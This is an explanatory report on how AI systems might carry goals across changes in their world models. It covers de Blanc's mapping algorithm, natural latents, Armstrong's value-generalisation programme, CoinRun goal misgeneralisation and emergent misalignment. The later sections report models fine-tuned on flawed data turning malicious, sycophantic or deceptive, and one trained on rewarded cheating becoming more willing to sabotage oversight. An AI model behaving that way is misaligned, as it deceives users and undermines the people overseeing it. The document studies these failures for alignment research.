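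Parfit also showed that we can get there without adding up welfare. Suppose we start with ten people at 100 and add ten at 50 without affecting the first ten. This doesn't seem to make things worse. We then move all twenty to 80. The total and the average both rise, and the inequality disappears, so this seems an improvement. Twenty people at 80 then appear better than ten at 100. If we repeat the two steps often enough, we reach an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

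The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about how far we can avoid such results. One published in 2011 uses five conditions:

- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
- **General non-extreme priority:** there is some number n such that raising n people from barely positive to very high welfare is enough to make up for a slight loss to one person, whatever that person's level and whoever else exists.
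- **Non-elitism:** a slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level, when everyone else's welfare lies between the original levels.
- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- **Weak quality addition:** for any existing population, there is a group of people with very high welfare, and a number of very bad lives, such that adding the group is at least as good as adding the bad lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

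No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five. The total view violates the last of these, because enough lives barely worth living can outweigh anything else. The average view violates weak non-sadism, as the table illustrates on a small scale.

### Choosing what to give up

One response is to accept an incomplete ranking. We could hold that ten people at 100 and the same ten with ten more at 50 are incomparable. Then twenty people at 80 can be better than the second outcome without being better than the first, which blocks Parfit's argument. This does not by itself avoid Arrhenius's theorem, which doesn't assume completeness. Four of the theorem's conditions require one outcome to be at least as good as another, so if we leave those outcomes unranked, we give up a condition. We could replace "at least as good as" with "not worse than", but we would then have less guidance about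 what to do.

Others give up a different law. Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, questions transitivity, which both Askell's argument and Arrhenius's theorem depend on. Economists often discount future welfare. This can make infinite totals finite, but it violates even finite anonymity, because later benefits count for less. Bostrom also considers restricting the domain, as Lebesgue did with length, for instance by counting only the effects of our own acts.

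Some philosophers keep the total view and accept the repugnant conclusion. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists argued that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the conclusion. Michael Huemer argues that our intuitions against it are unreliable, partly because we can't properly imagine very large numbers and so react to two trillion people much as we do to two billion.

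Huemer's doubt also affects Arrhenius's conditions, because several of them concern what happens when enough people gain or when any number of lives is added. It helps less with infinite populations. In the conflict between u and v, one person gains and nobody loses, so we don't have to imagine how much good a huge number of small benefits would do.

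## Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Philosophers who extend total welfare to infinitely many people still know what they mean by a person. An agent whose model of the world changes may first have to work out which states in the new model correspond to the old ones its goal refers to. Researchers have proposed several ways to find this correspondence. As with the mathematical extensions, we can ask whether each method gives no answer, one answer or many.

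### De Blanc's algorithm

De Blanc works with models that have finitely many states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent never sees the state itself, only a sensor reading whose probabilities depend on it. When the model changes, the states change, but the actions and the possible readings stay the same. The algorithm uses them to connect the two models:

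1. Look for a map φ that translates each new state into the old model. The translation can be uncertain, for instance one old state with probability ½ and another with probability ½.
2. Look for a second map in the opposite direction.
3. Test how well each model can stand in for the other. To test the old model, translate a new state into it, let it predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for corresponding states.
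4. Add up the mismatches over all states and actions, and adjust the two maps to make the total as small as possible. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ translates it into.

The best map doesn't depend on the names of the states. If the two models differed only in those names, the map would match the models exactly. De Blanc expects a good match in other cases too, because both models describe the same reality.

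De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and different runs got stuck at different solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It translated the new middle position into the old second and third positions, with a probability of about ½ each. The right end of the longer corridor therefore gets utility 1 and every other position gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

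Translating between the two models loses some information. If we translate an old position into the new model and back, we get the same position at least 85% of the time. If we translate the new middle position into the old model and back, we get it again only about 28% of the time, because no single old position corresponds to it.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The paper leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors, or time steps of a different size. The method therefore doesn't yet cover de Blanc's own example of an agent that has to maintain a temperature after switching from a classical to a quantum model of physics.

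### Two maps that fit equally well

Suppose an agent looks after a machine in a cellar. In its old model, the machine is either on, with utility 1, or off, with utility 0. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or press a button, which switches the machine between on and off. A meter shows high power when the machine is on and low power when it is off, except that in either state it shows medium power a tenth of the time. In the old model, these medium readings are glitches.

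The agent then learns that the machine consists of a pump and a fan, which use equal amounts of power. The button switches both, so if only one is running, pressing it stops that one and starts the other. The meter shows medium power when exactly one is running. The new model has four states, and we can translate them into the old model in two ways, by taking "on" to mean that the pump is running or that the fan is:

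| New state | Utility if "on" means the pump | Utility if "on" means the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Both running | 1 | 1 |
| Only the pump | 1 | 0 |
| Only the fan | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Under both maps, pressing the button turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on", as in the old model. If we swap the pump and the fan throughout the new model, none of its predictions change, so the two maps get the same score.

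Now suppose only the pump is running. Under the pump map, waiting gives utility 1 and pressing the button gives 0. Under the fan map, these utilities are reversed. The maps fit equally well but lead to opposite actions.

A compromise map that counts each of the two middle states as half on would make the agent indifferent, but it scores worse because it translates "only the pump" and "only the fan" into the same mixture.

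De Blanc's method always produces a map, even when a goal has no successor in the new model. If an agent wanted to increase the vitalists' life force, the method would still produce a least bad translation, and only a large total mismatch would warn the designer. In the cellar example, two maps are equally good, and the program's random starting values could decide whether the agent ends up caring about the pump or the fan. A designer would do better to see both candidates. Armstrong's programme for value extrapolation similarly starts by producing several candidate goals from training data.

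A critic on the discussion site LessWrong objected that the agent should rarely need to search for a map, because evidence for a new model usually suggests the map as well. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. The objection works for the corridor, since whatever revealed a fifth position would probably have shown where it was. But in the cellar, the agent could open the casing, find a pump and a fan, and still not know which one its designers wanted to keep running.

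The critic also worried about goals that can be achieved to many different degrees. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of 10 positions, then finds that there are 100. If each old position corresponds to ten new ones with equal utility, the agent has no reason to move within a group of ten. De Blanc's uncertain maps can make these jumps in utility more gradual. If the four old corridor positions had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the map above would give the five new ones about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But equal steps of 0.75 would also be reasonable. The critic suggested preferring utility functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. These are tie-breaking conditions, like the one that selected the gamma function, and the designer would have to supply them.

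### Keeping the old values

Constantin's proposal is simplest when an agent adds new concepts and keeps all its old ones. In a post from May 2015, Constantin describes an ontology as a network of concepts that carry values. To evaluate a situation, the agent works out which concepts apply to it, directly or by inference, and takes a weighted sum of their values. The agent should also judge any change to its ontology by its current values. Constantin points out that people would refuse a pill that turned them into sociopaths, even though they would be happy with the result afterward.

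In *Extension & Universality*, Constantin asks what should happen to an agent's values when its ontology changes. The agent should choose the best map between the old and new ontologies, in roughly de Blanc's sense. If it then maps its new utilities back to the old ontology, they should mostly match the old utilities, so that the best decision remains the best. When the new ontology contains the old one, this means that the old concepts should keep their values.

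Constantin illustrates this with a statistical model that predicts SAT scores from demographic variables. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared errors, and adding a variable doesn't change it. But this goal refers only to scores and predictions, so it would stay well defined even if we replaced every variable in the model. The example therefore avoids the problem that de Blanc's agent faces.

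The restriction condition alone allows many extensions, because it doesn't limit the values of the new concepts. The Hahn–Banach theorem, which Constantin thought might be relevant, doesn't always narrow them down to one. Suppose an old concept applies to a situation to degree x and contributes x to its value, and a new concept applies to degree y. For any c, the rule x + cy gives the old answer when y is 0. The theorem lets us also require that the value never exceed the size of (x, y). If we measure size by |x| + |y|, any c from −1 to 1 works. If we measure it by √(x² + y²), only c = 0 works, which gives the new concept no value.

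Constantin's way of adding up values creates another difficulty. If you bring soup to a sick friend, the act counts as good three times, once in itself, once as generosity and once as virtue. Constantin thinks this is desirable, because it favours acts that are good at several levels of generality. But suppose each of the three is worth 1, and the agent starts without the concept of generosity. The act is worth 2 before the agent learns the concept and 3 afterwards. If the alternative is worth 2.5 throughout, the agent switches to bringing the soup, although every old concept has kept its value. In this report's terms, the values of concepts have been extended, but the new evaluation of whole situations is only an analogue of the old one.

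The "universality" in the title means that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. Constantin thought this might help show that a neural network could satisfy the condition. But universality would not help the agent choose an extension, because the network could represent every candidate.

### Generalised models

Armstrong wanted a single framework that could describe any model of the world, and the transitions between models too. A *generalised model* has three parts:

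- **Features**, such as temperature, each with a set of possible values.
- **Environments**, which are the combinations of feature values that the model considers.
- **Probabilities** for the environments, which may be missing for some of them and need not add up to 1.

A transition links environments in an old model with environments in a new one, and one environment may have several links. Any set of old environments must be no more probable than the set of all new environments linked to it, and the same must hold in the other direction. The models and transitions then form a *category*, which is a collection of objects with arrows between them, called *morphisms*, that we can follow one after another.

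These conditions allow very different transitions for the machine in the cellar. Suppose the old model makes "on" and "off" equally likely, while the new model assigns 45% to both parts running, 45% to neither, and 5% to each of the middle states. The pump map meets the conditions because the new states linked to "on" have a total probability of 50%. The fan map also meets them, as does a transition that links each middle state to both "on" and "off". Even linking every old environment to every new one is allowed if the probabilities in each model add up to 1, though such a transition is useless for translating a goal.

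The conditions can also rule out a sensible map. Suppose the new model instead gives 60% to both running, 20% to neither and 10% to each middle state. Under the pump map, the states linked to "on" now total 70%, more than the old 50%, so the map fails. But learning that a machine runs more often than we thought shouldn't change what it means for the machine to be on.

Armstrong mentions this weakness in the slides. Changes to the environments fit well into the framework, but improvements to the probabilities do not, and the features are not well integrated. As a result, transitions are "not so easy to understand", though making them easy to understand was one of his aims for the framework.

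*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, an essay by a category theorist, reports that Armstrong used the framework only as a convenient mental tool and was not yet convinced that category theory would help with splintering. The essay argues that a suitable class of morphisms should exist, but that nobody has identified it. Until somebody does, mathematicians can't prove the theorems that would make the framework useful, such as one showing that a certain way of updating a model must fail.

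### Natural latents

The methods so far look for a good map between two given models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask under what conditions we can be sure, before seeing the other model, that a concept will translate into it. They consider *latents*, unobserved variables, such as the temperature of a gas, that a model uses to explain observations.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob uses. Two properties matter:

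- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent.

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. For example, if two photographs of the same bicycle both show its colour but are otherwise unrelated, the colour is a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also has the mediation property. Suppose Bob explains the photographs by the chemistry of the paint. By mediation, the photographs are independent once the chemistry is fixed. If red and blue were both still possible, one photograph could then show red and the other blue. But two photographs of the same bicycle always show the same colour, so the chemistry must determine the colour.

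The converse also holds for any latent of Alice's that has the mediation property. Bob may use the first photograph itself as a latent, because once we know it, we can learn nothing more about it from the second. If Alice's latent is guaranteed to translate, the first photograph must determine it. The second must also determine it, by the same argument. Alice's latent is then redundant, and because it also has the mediation property, it is natural.

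If two latents are natural for the same pair of observations, each determines the other. So there is at most one natural latent, apart from renaming its values, and often there is none. Suppose two unreliable thermometers show either "warm" or "cold" and agree 80% of the time. Every combination of readings can occur, so the only variable that each reading determines with certainty on its own is a constant. But a constant doesn't explain why the thermometers usually agree.

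Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first result.

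Natural latents could help the agent that has to maintain a temperature. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because we can estimate it from any one region, and once we know it, well-separated regions are nearly independent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two regions and explains the connection between them, its latents must approximately determine the temperature. The agent could then keep its goal, and wherever these conditions hold, they would determine the successor to its old concept of temperature.

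Wentworth and Lorell previously used a looser definition that didn't require the observations to determine the latent. A reader of their August 2025 post on the two definitions gave the example of a bathroom where the mirror fogs up at the same temperatures at which you get goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin gives you no more information about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The two observations determine only whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

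The 2025 post offered a proof that a latent of the looser kind always comes with one of the stricter kind, with a comparable error. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in that proof after about 20 hours of work. In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux* gave a new, computer-checked proof, written with the help of language models, that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. That bound would allow an error of 0.001 bits to become 1.771 bits, more than a yes-or-no variable can contain. Readers soon lowered the bound to below 7 and showed that the factor must be greater than 2.

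Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers models with many latents, some of which affect only a few observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. In the ideal case, each latent and the broader latents above it correspond, as a group, to the same group in the other agent's model. This is closer to what most goals would need, since they usually involve several related concepts.

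### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two observations, but a change of model often changes the predictions. For example, the observations might be a photograph of the pump and a photograph of the fan. In the old model the pump and the fan always run together, so either photograph shows whether the machine is on, and "on" is a natural latent. In the new model one can run without the other. This splinters the concept "on", and it also means the two models make different predictions about the photographs, so the theorem doesn't apply. A reply in the comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents* concedes that the theorems are not always robust when the agents only approximately agree, so the theorem's guarantee may fail even if the pump and the fan are rarely out of step. Another version of the theory partly avoids this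 problem.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about a valued thing that the observations don't reveal. *The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a remote country that doesn't appear in the pictures. The person would probably rank that world the same as a similar one without the genocide, despite caring a great deal about the difference. Similarly, someone who hides their pain may show no sign of it in their face or words. Bob's model could predict both correctly without containing anything that determines whether the person is in pain. It might still contain such a variable, but Alice couldn't count on it.

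## Stuart Armstrong's programme for extending concepts and values

Under De Blanc's program, chance would have determined whether the agent in the cellar tried to keep the pump or the fan running. Stuart Armstrong wants a system in that position to first generate several candidate extensions of its goal, here "keep the pump running" and "keep the fan running". It would then choose among them, perhaps by asking a person, or hedge by looking for a plan that does reasonably well on all of them.

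Armstrong has concentrated on the first stage, getting the right extension onto the list, which he told AXRP may be harder than picking it out afterwards. In his example, an AI learns its goal from videos of happy people. This data fits two goals, making people happy and making videos of happy people. An AI that pursued the second might fill the world with videos, but if it has both goals on its list, a designer can reject the second. Armstrong strongly believes that an AI with a good model of the world would find the first goal fairly easily, since the videos have much more to do with people's happiness than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, though he acknowledges he hasn't proved this.

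### Hedging between candidates

Armstrong suggests that the AI use a *conservative mix* of the goals if nobody can tell it which one is right. If R1 is the number of happy people and R2 is the number of videos, the AI maximises log R1 + log R2 instead of R1 + R2.

Suppose it has a budget of 100 units, and one unit can make 1 person happy or produce 1,000 videos. If it spends x units on people and the rest on videos, then R1 = x and R2 = 1,000(100 − x).

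- **Plain sum:** x + 1,000(100 − x) = 100,000 − 999x. This is largest when x = 0, so the AI makes 100,000 videos and nobody happy.
- **Conservative mix:** log x + log(100 − x) + log 1,000. This is largest when x(100 − x) is largest, at x = 50. The AI makes 50 people happy and produces 50,000 videos.

With logarithms, each doubling counts equally, so the AI gains little from making more videos once it has a huge number. It also no longer matters that videos are easy to make, because the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant.

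The hedge wastes half the budget, and more as the list of candidates grows. If nine unwanted goals shared the budget with happy people, people would get a tenth of it. The result also depends on where we start counting. If 150 people are already happy and R1 includes them, the AI maximises (150 + x)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 0, and the whole budget goes on videos again. Somebody has to choose the zero point, because the training data don't determine it.

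Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a harder case. Suppose an AI should keep Filan's bank balance high. One candidate goal is to keep it high always. Another is to keep it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low from then on. The blockchain is a public record of transactions that gets longer almost every day. The two goals agree about every day so far, but once it reaches that length, a balance worth x under the first goal is worth −x under the second. The plain sum is then 0 whatever the AI does, and the conservative mix would need the logarithm of a negative number.

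Armstrong conceded that the mix fails for strictly opposed goals, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". But he thought an AI could ignore most such candidates, because if Filan's preferences were going to reverse, something in his words or behaviour should hint at it. Armstrong also argued that strange candidates tend to cancel out, because for each one in which the preferences reverse, there is another in which they suddenly become twice as strong.

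Filan asked why the reversed candidate wouldn't cancel the ordinary one instead. Whether it does depends on the candidates' weights. With equal weights, x, −x and 2x average to 2x/3, so the AI would still want a high balance, but only because the list also includes 2x. Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, which is to justify any inference from past to future. He appealed to simplicity, to the fact that human values rarely reverse for no reason, and to people's own wishes about how their values should change. He was also willing to write a rule against unexplained reversals into the algorithm by hand. That rule would be a sensible tie-breaker, but it comes from the designer's judgement rather than from the mix.

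### When the coin moves

Researchers have studied a simple version of the problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

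This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" give the same reward on every training level, so both extend what the agents learned there. "Go to the tall wall beside the coin" does too, though further tests suggested that the agents were moving right rather than seeking the wall.

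The agents didn't ignore the coin completely. They missed it less often than an agent to which the coin was invisible would have.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is less clear that this was a mistake, because nothing in the agent's training showed whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they still collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

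Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Rewards from a small part of the new domain were enough to select the right extension for all of it. But the designers already knew that the coin might move. For a goal such as human happiness, they may not know which features that occur together in training will occur separately in new situations.

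### How unlabelled data produce candidates

Armstrong and colleagues at the start-up Aligned AI began with an image benchmark called happy faces, which they had recently published when Armstrong spoke to AXRP in 2022. It starts with smiling faces marked "happy" and unsmiling faces marked "sad". In later pictures the two can conflict, as when a smiling face has "sad" written on it. An algorithm has to detect the mismatch and produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text. Armstrong uses the task as a toy model of an AI that learns to change the label instead of making people happy.

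*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives a method for problems of this kind. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, while a second, unlabelled set contains both animals on both backgrounds.

1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must classify the labelled pictures correctly.
2. At the same time, penalise any two heads for high *mutual information* on the unlabelled pictures, meaning that the answers of one reveal the answers of the other.
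3. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few.
4. Keep the head that gets most of those labels right.

If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, two heads that both classify by the animal share 1 bit of information per picture. A head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background share none, so training favours that pair. One labelled picture of a cow on sand is then enough to choose between the two heads.

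Mutual information is just as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree. The penalty therefore discourages a pair of exact opposites like Filan's. But it would fail to separate animal from background if every unlabelled picture showed a cow on sand or a camel on grass, because a head that classified by animal and a head that classified by background would then always disagree.

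In the AXRP interview, Armstrong uses handwritten digits to explain what the unlabelled data contribute. Each training picture shows either a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could just as well rely on the upper left curve of one zero, or on any of hundreds of other details.

If we cut each picture into four pieces, the left and right halves of each digit, and let each piece come from a zero or a one, there are 16 combinations. The labels cover only two of them. A rule could give either label to each of the other 14, so 2^14 = 16,384 rules fit the labels.

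Now suppose the unlabelled pictures show only whole digits, sometimes a zero above a one or a one above a zero. The halves of a digit always match, so two new combinations occur, and the possible rules classify them in only four ways: follow the top digit, follow the bottom digit, answer "one" if either digit is a one, or answer "one" only if both are. If the unlabelled pictures had instead mixed left and right halves, different features would have varied separately. The new data reduce the number of extensions worth considering, but they don't determine which one we wanted.

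### The ACE agent

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the same idea to the game, using an algorithm called ACE. They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, receiving no reward and recording images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with those from the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

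The researchers tried both ways of finishing the job. In one version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin. In the "prudent" version, nobody chose, and the agent maximised the average of the two rewards. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes up or down, at random | 55.50% |
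| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent often hits the coin just by moving right. Standard training raised that rate by 3.63 percentage points, and ACE with a human choice raised it by 16.20. The plain average failed badly with the videos but worked fairly well here, because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right.

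The comparison somewhat favours ACE, because after the human choice its agent practised for 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward, and the standard agent didn't. Still, practice alone doesn't explain why the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. More seriously, ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't rerun it or find out why it missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

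The 2023 paper expressed the hope that ACE could become a full solution to goal misgeneralisation. There is little published evidence for this so far. In 2026 Armstrong reported that ACE had also distinguished tanks from dark skies, using pictures in which every tank appeared on a cloudy day. He warned that an ordinary image classifier could pass such tests after seeing enough pictures of tanks, and that passing them this way would not show whether it could extend a concept.

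### Definitions, distinctions and the order of extension

In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong uses the term *distinction* for a test that separates members of a category from everything else we expect to meet. For example, a classifier that has learned to detect dark skies can pick out every tank in its training pictures without having learned what a tank is. Armstrong contrasts a distinction with a definition by example, where we point to some dogs and let the learner work out the natural category they belong to.

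According to legend, Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition rather than conclude that the chicken might be human. Armstrong infers that "featherless biped" had only ever distinguished humans from the other creatures of Athens, and that Plato was correcting it using a concept of humans he had learned from examples.

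The two also extend differently. Suppose the only dogs you have ever seen were small and black, and nothing else around you was. "Small and black" would then pick out dogs perfectly, but in a wider world it includes small black rocks and excludes white poodles. This explains well how the classifier fails, but it is less helpful as a remedy, because it assumes that the examples have one natural extension, and Armstrong allows that they may have several.

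Armstrong also claims that extending a concept in stages can produce a different result from extending it all at once. In his example, someone who knows only small black dogs encounters wolves and Saint Bernards before any other animals. They might count both as dogs and, after meeting the other animals, settle on a category of dogs and wolves. Or they might exclude Saint Bernards and end up with "small dogs". Someone who met all the animals at once would probably arrive at the ordinary concept of a dog. A commenter found the general claim plausible but the dog example unconvincing, and couldn't think of a better one.

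A numerical example shows that the claim is correct for at least one simple rule. Place animals on a line, with a known dog at 0 and a known non-dog at 10. Give each new animal the label of the nearest animal that already has one. Two new animals are at 4 and 6:

- **Both at once:** 4 is nearer to 0, so it is a dog. 6 is nearer to 10, so it is not.
- **4 first:** 4 is a dog. Then 6 is nearer to 4 than to 10, so it is a dog too.
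- **6 first:** 6 is not a dog. Then 4 is nearer to 6 than to 0, so it is not one either.

Similarly, 4^(1/2) could be −2 when exponents were limited to multiples of ½, but not once every fraction was allowed.

An AI that revised its goal after every change in its world model could therefore drift to a goal its designers would have rejected at the start. In the numerical example, we can prevent this drift by always comparing new animals with the original two. But then the learner could never benefit from later corrections, and people sometimes think their later moral judgements are better than their first ones.

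### The 2026 research programme

In July and August 2026 Armstrong published a series of posts to recruit colleagues and funding for a larger programme, now under the name "value generalisation". Armstrong divides the work into three stages:

1. The system recognises that a situation is new in a way that matters for its values. Situations are new all the time, and most of the novelty is harmless.
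2. It works out which concepts bear on the new situation, so that it can at least ask a person a useful question.
3. It extends its values well enough to reach a good decision, with less and less human help.

The second stage addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments. In CoinRun, the researchers could show a person two pictures. But as a reader of Armstrong's earlier work pointed out, nobody knows how to do the same when two obscure abstract concepts diverge inside an advanced system.

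Armstrong's central claim is that we cannot split alignment into simpler problems unless the system can already generalise values. He argues from methods he has worked on himself, such as making an AI indifferent to being switched off. An indifferent AI won't resist, but it also won't protect the off-switch, and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. We want the AI to respect the purpose of the switch, and to do that it would have to extend the concept of "purpose" to new cases.

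Asking people for uncoerced, well-informed feedback has the same problem. A parent might want an AI to say "do this or your child will die" if that were true and there were no time to explain. The same words would be coercion if the AI had arranged the danger.

These examples show that several methods need some ability to extend concepts, but not that every method needs the full ability. Armstrong considers whether another method plus a little generalisation would be enough, but he would count that combination as a solution to value generalisation, which makes the claim very hard to refute. He also says the programme rests on the judgement call that it makes sense to treat all these problems as one.

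Armstrong expects success to have a drawback, because a system that can extend values will also be better at extending its picture of the world, and so more capable. He concludes that researchers should start early, while systems are weaker, and prefers to do the work in a company whose ethics board owns the inventions and can block their use.

### The plucked chicken

Armstrong also claims that current language models lack what he calls strong generalisation, the human ability to keep track of what is going on in an unfamiliar situation. To illustrate this, he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story about Diogenes. In his version, a scientist has defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, is not a real human. Another listener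 objects that the fellow fits the definition.

The model's response supported the objector. It mentioned the resemblance to Plato and Diogenes and recommended using a plucked bird to attack the definition, but it didn't raise the possibility that the "fellow" was a plucked bird.

The test is a single prompt, and Armstrong reports no comparison with human readers, many of whom would surely assume that a "fellow" is a man. He admits that the wording is misleading but says that was the point, because future systems will face descriptions that are wrong by accident or by design. The test shows that the model accepted a false description despite a clue in the prompt, but not that people would have done better.

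One commenter objected that the test gives the model too little evidence. A phrase of five tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads, carries at most about 83 bits, while someone looking at a plucked chicken receives far more information and sees at once what it is. Armstrong agreed that a language model combined with a trained scene describer could solve this problem. But he expected the describer to fail on some other unfamiliar scene, and pointed to self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight for that reason. Driverless taxis do carry passengers, with remote staff to help in unusual situations, so the example is better evidence that these systems are less reliable in such situations than that they lack an ability altogether.

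The same commenter argued that human brains are neural networks too. Armstrong replied that part of the human skill is unconscious and has its own structure, which he hopes to copy. He cited the psychologist Gary Klein's research on how experts make decisions. When asked what the work would look like in practice, he declined to share all the details, and said only that it would not consist of training models on transcripts of people's moral reasoning. Another commenter thought that language models already extend values about as widely as people do, because they learn from human writing. Fine-tuning experiments can provide some evidence on this.

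Armstrong acknowledged that he and the optimists can both treat the same record as confirmation. Optimists point out that each failure has been fixed, while he emphasises the new failures that follow. The first phase of his programme is meant to include benchmarks that limit what an algorithm can learn beforehand, so that it can't pass just by having seen enough similar cases.

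## How trained language models extend values

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. They then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. These examples cover few of the situations the model will be used in, so they are consistent with many extensions, as the CoinRun levels were. Researchers can find out which extension a model has learned by fine-tuning it on one narrow subject and then asking it about others.

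### From insecure code to malice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies containing security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong advice, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each kind. They tested the copies on 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong advice about any of the subjects made the model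 broadly malicious, and training on correct advice did not.

At least two rules fit the insecure code. The narrow one is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. The broad one is to be malicious whatever the request, which also changes the model's answers on other subjects, though nobody had asked for that.

Models that learn the broad rule don't always follow it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports, with 168 prompts from outside those subjects. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. The effect also depends on the kind of training data. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

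### Why training favours the broad rule

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and from those the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of the ten seems to represent a toxic character. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and lowering it made the fine-tuned copies behave better.

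This suggests that the model already had a concept of a malicious character, presumably from human writing, and that fine-tuning made the model act like that character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Models trained to be sycophantic or to invent facts in one subject did the same in others. A trained "evil" character carried over less strongly.

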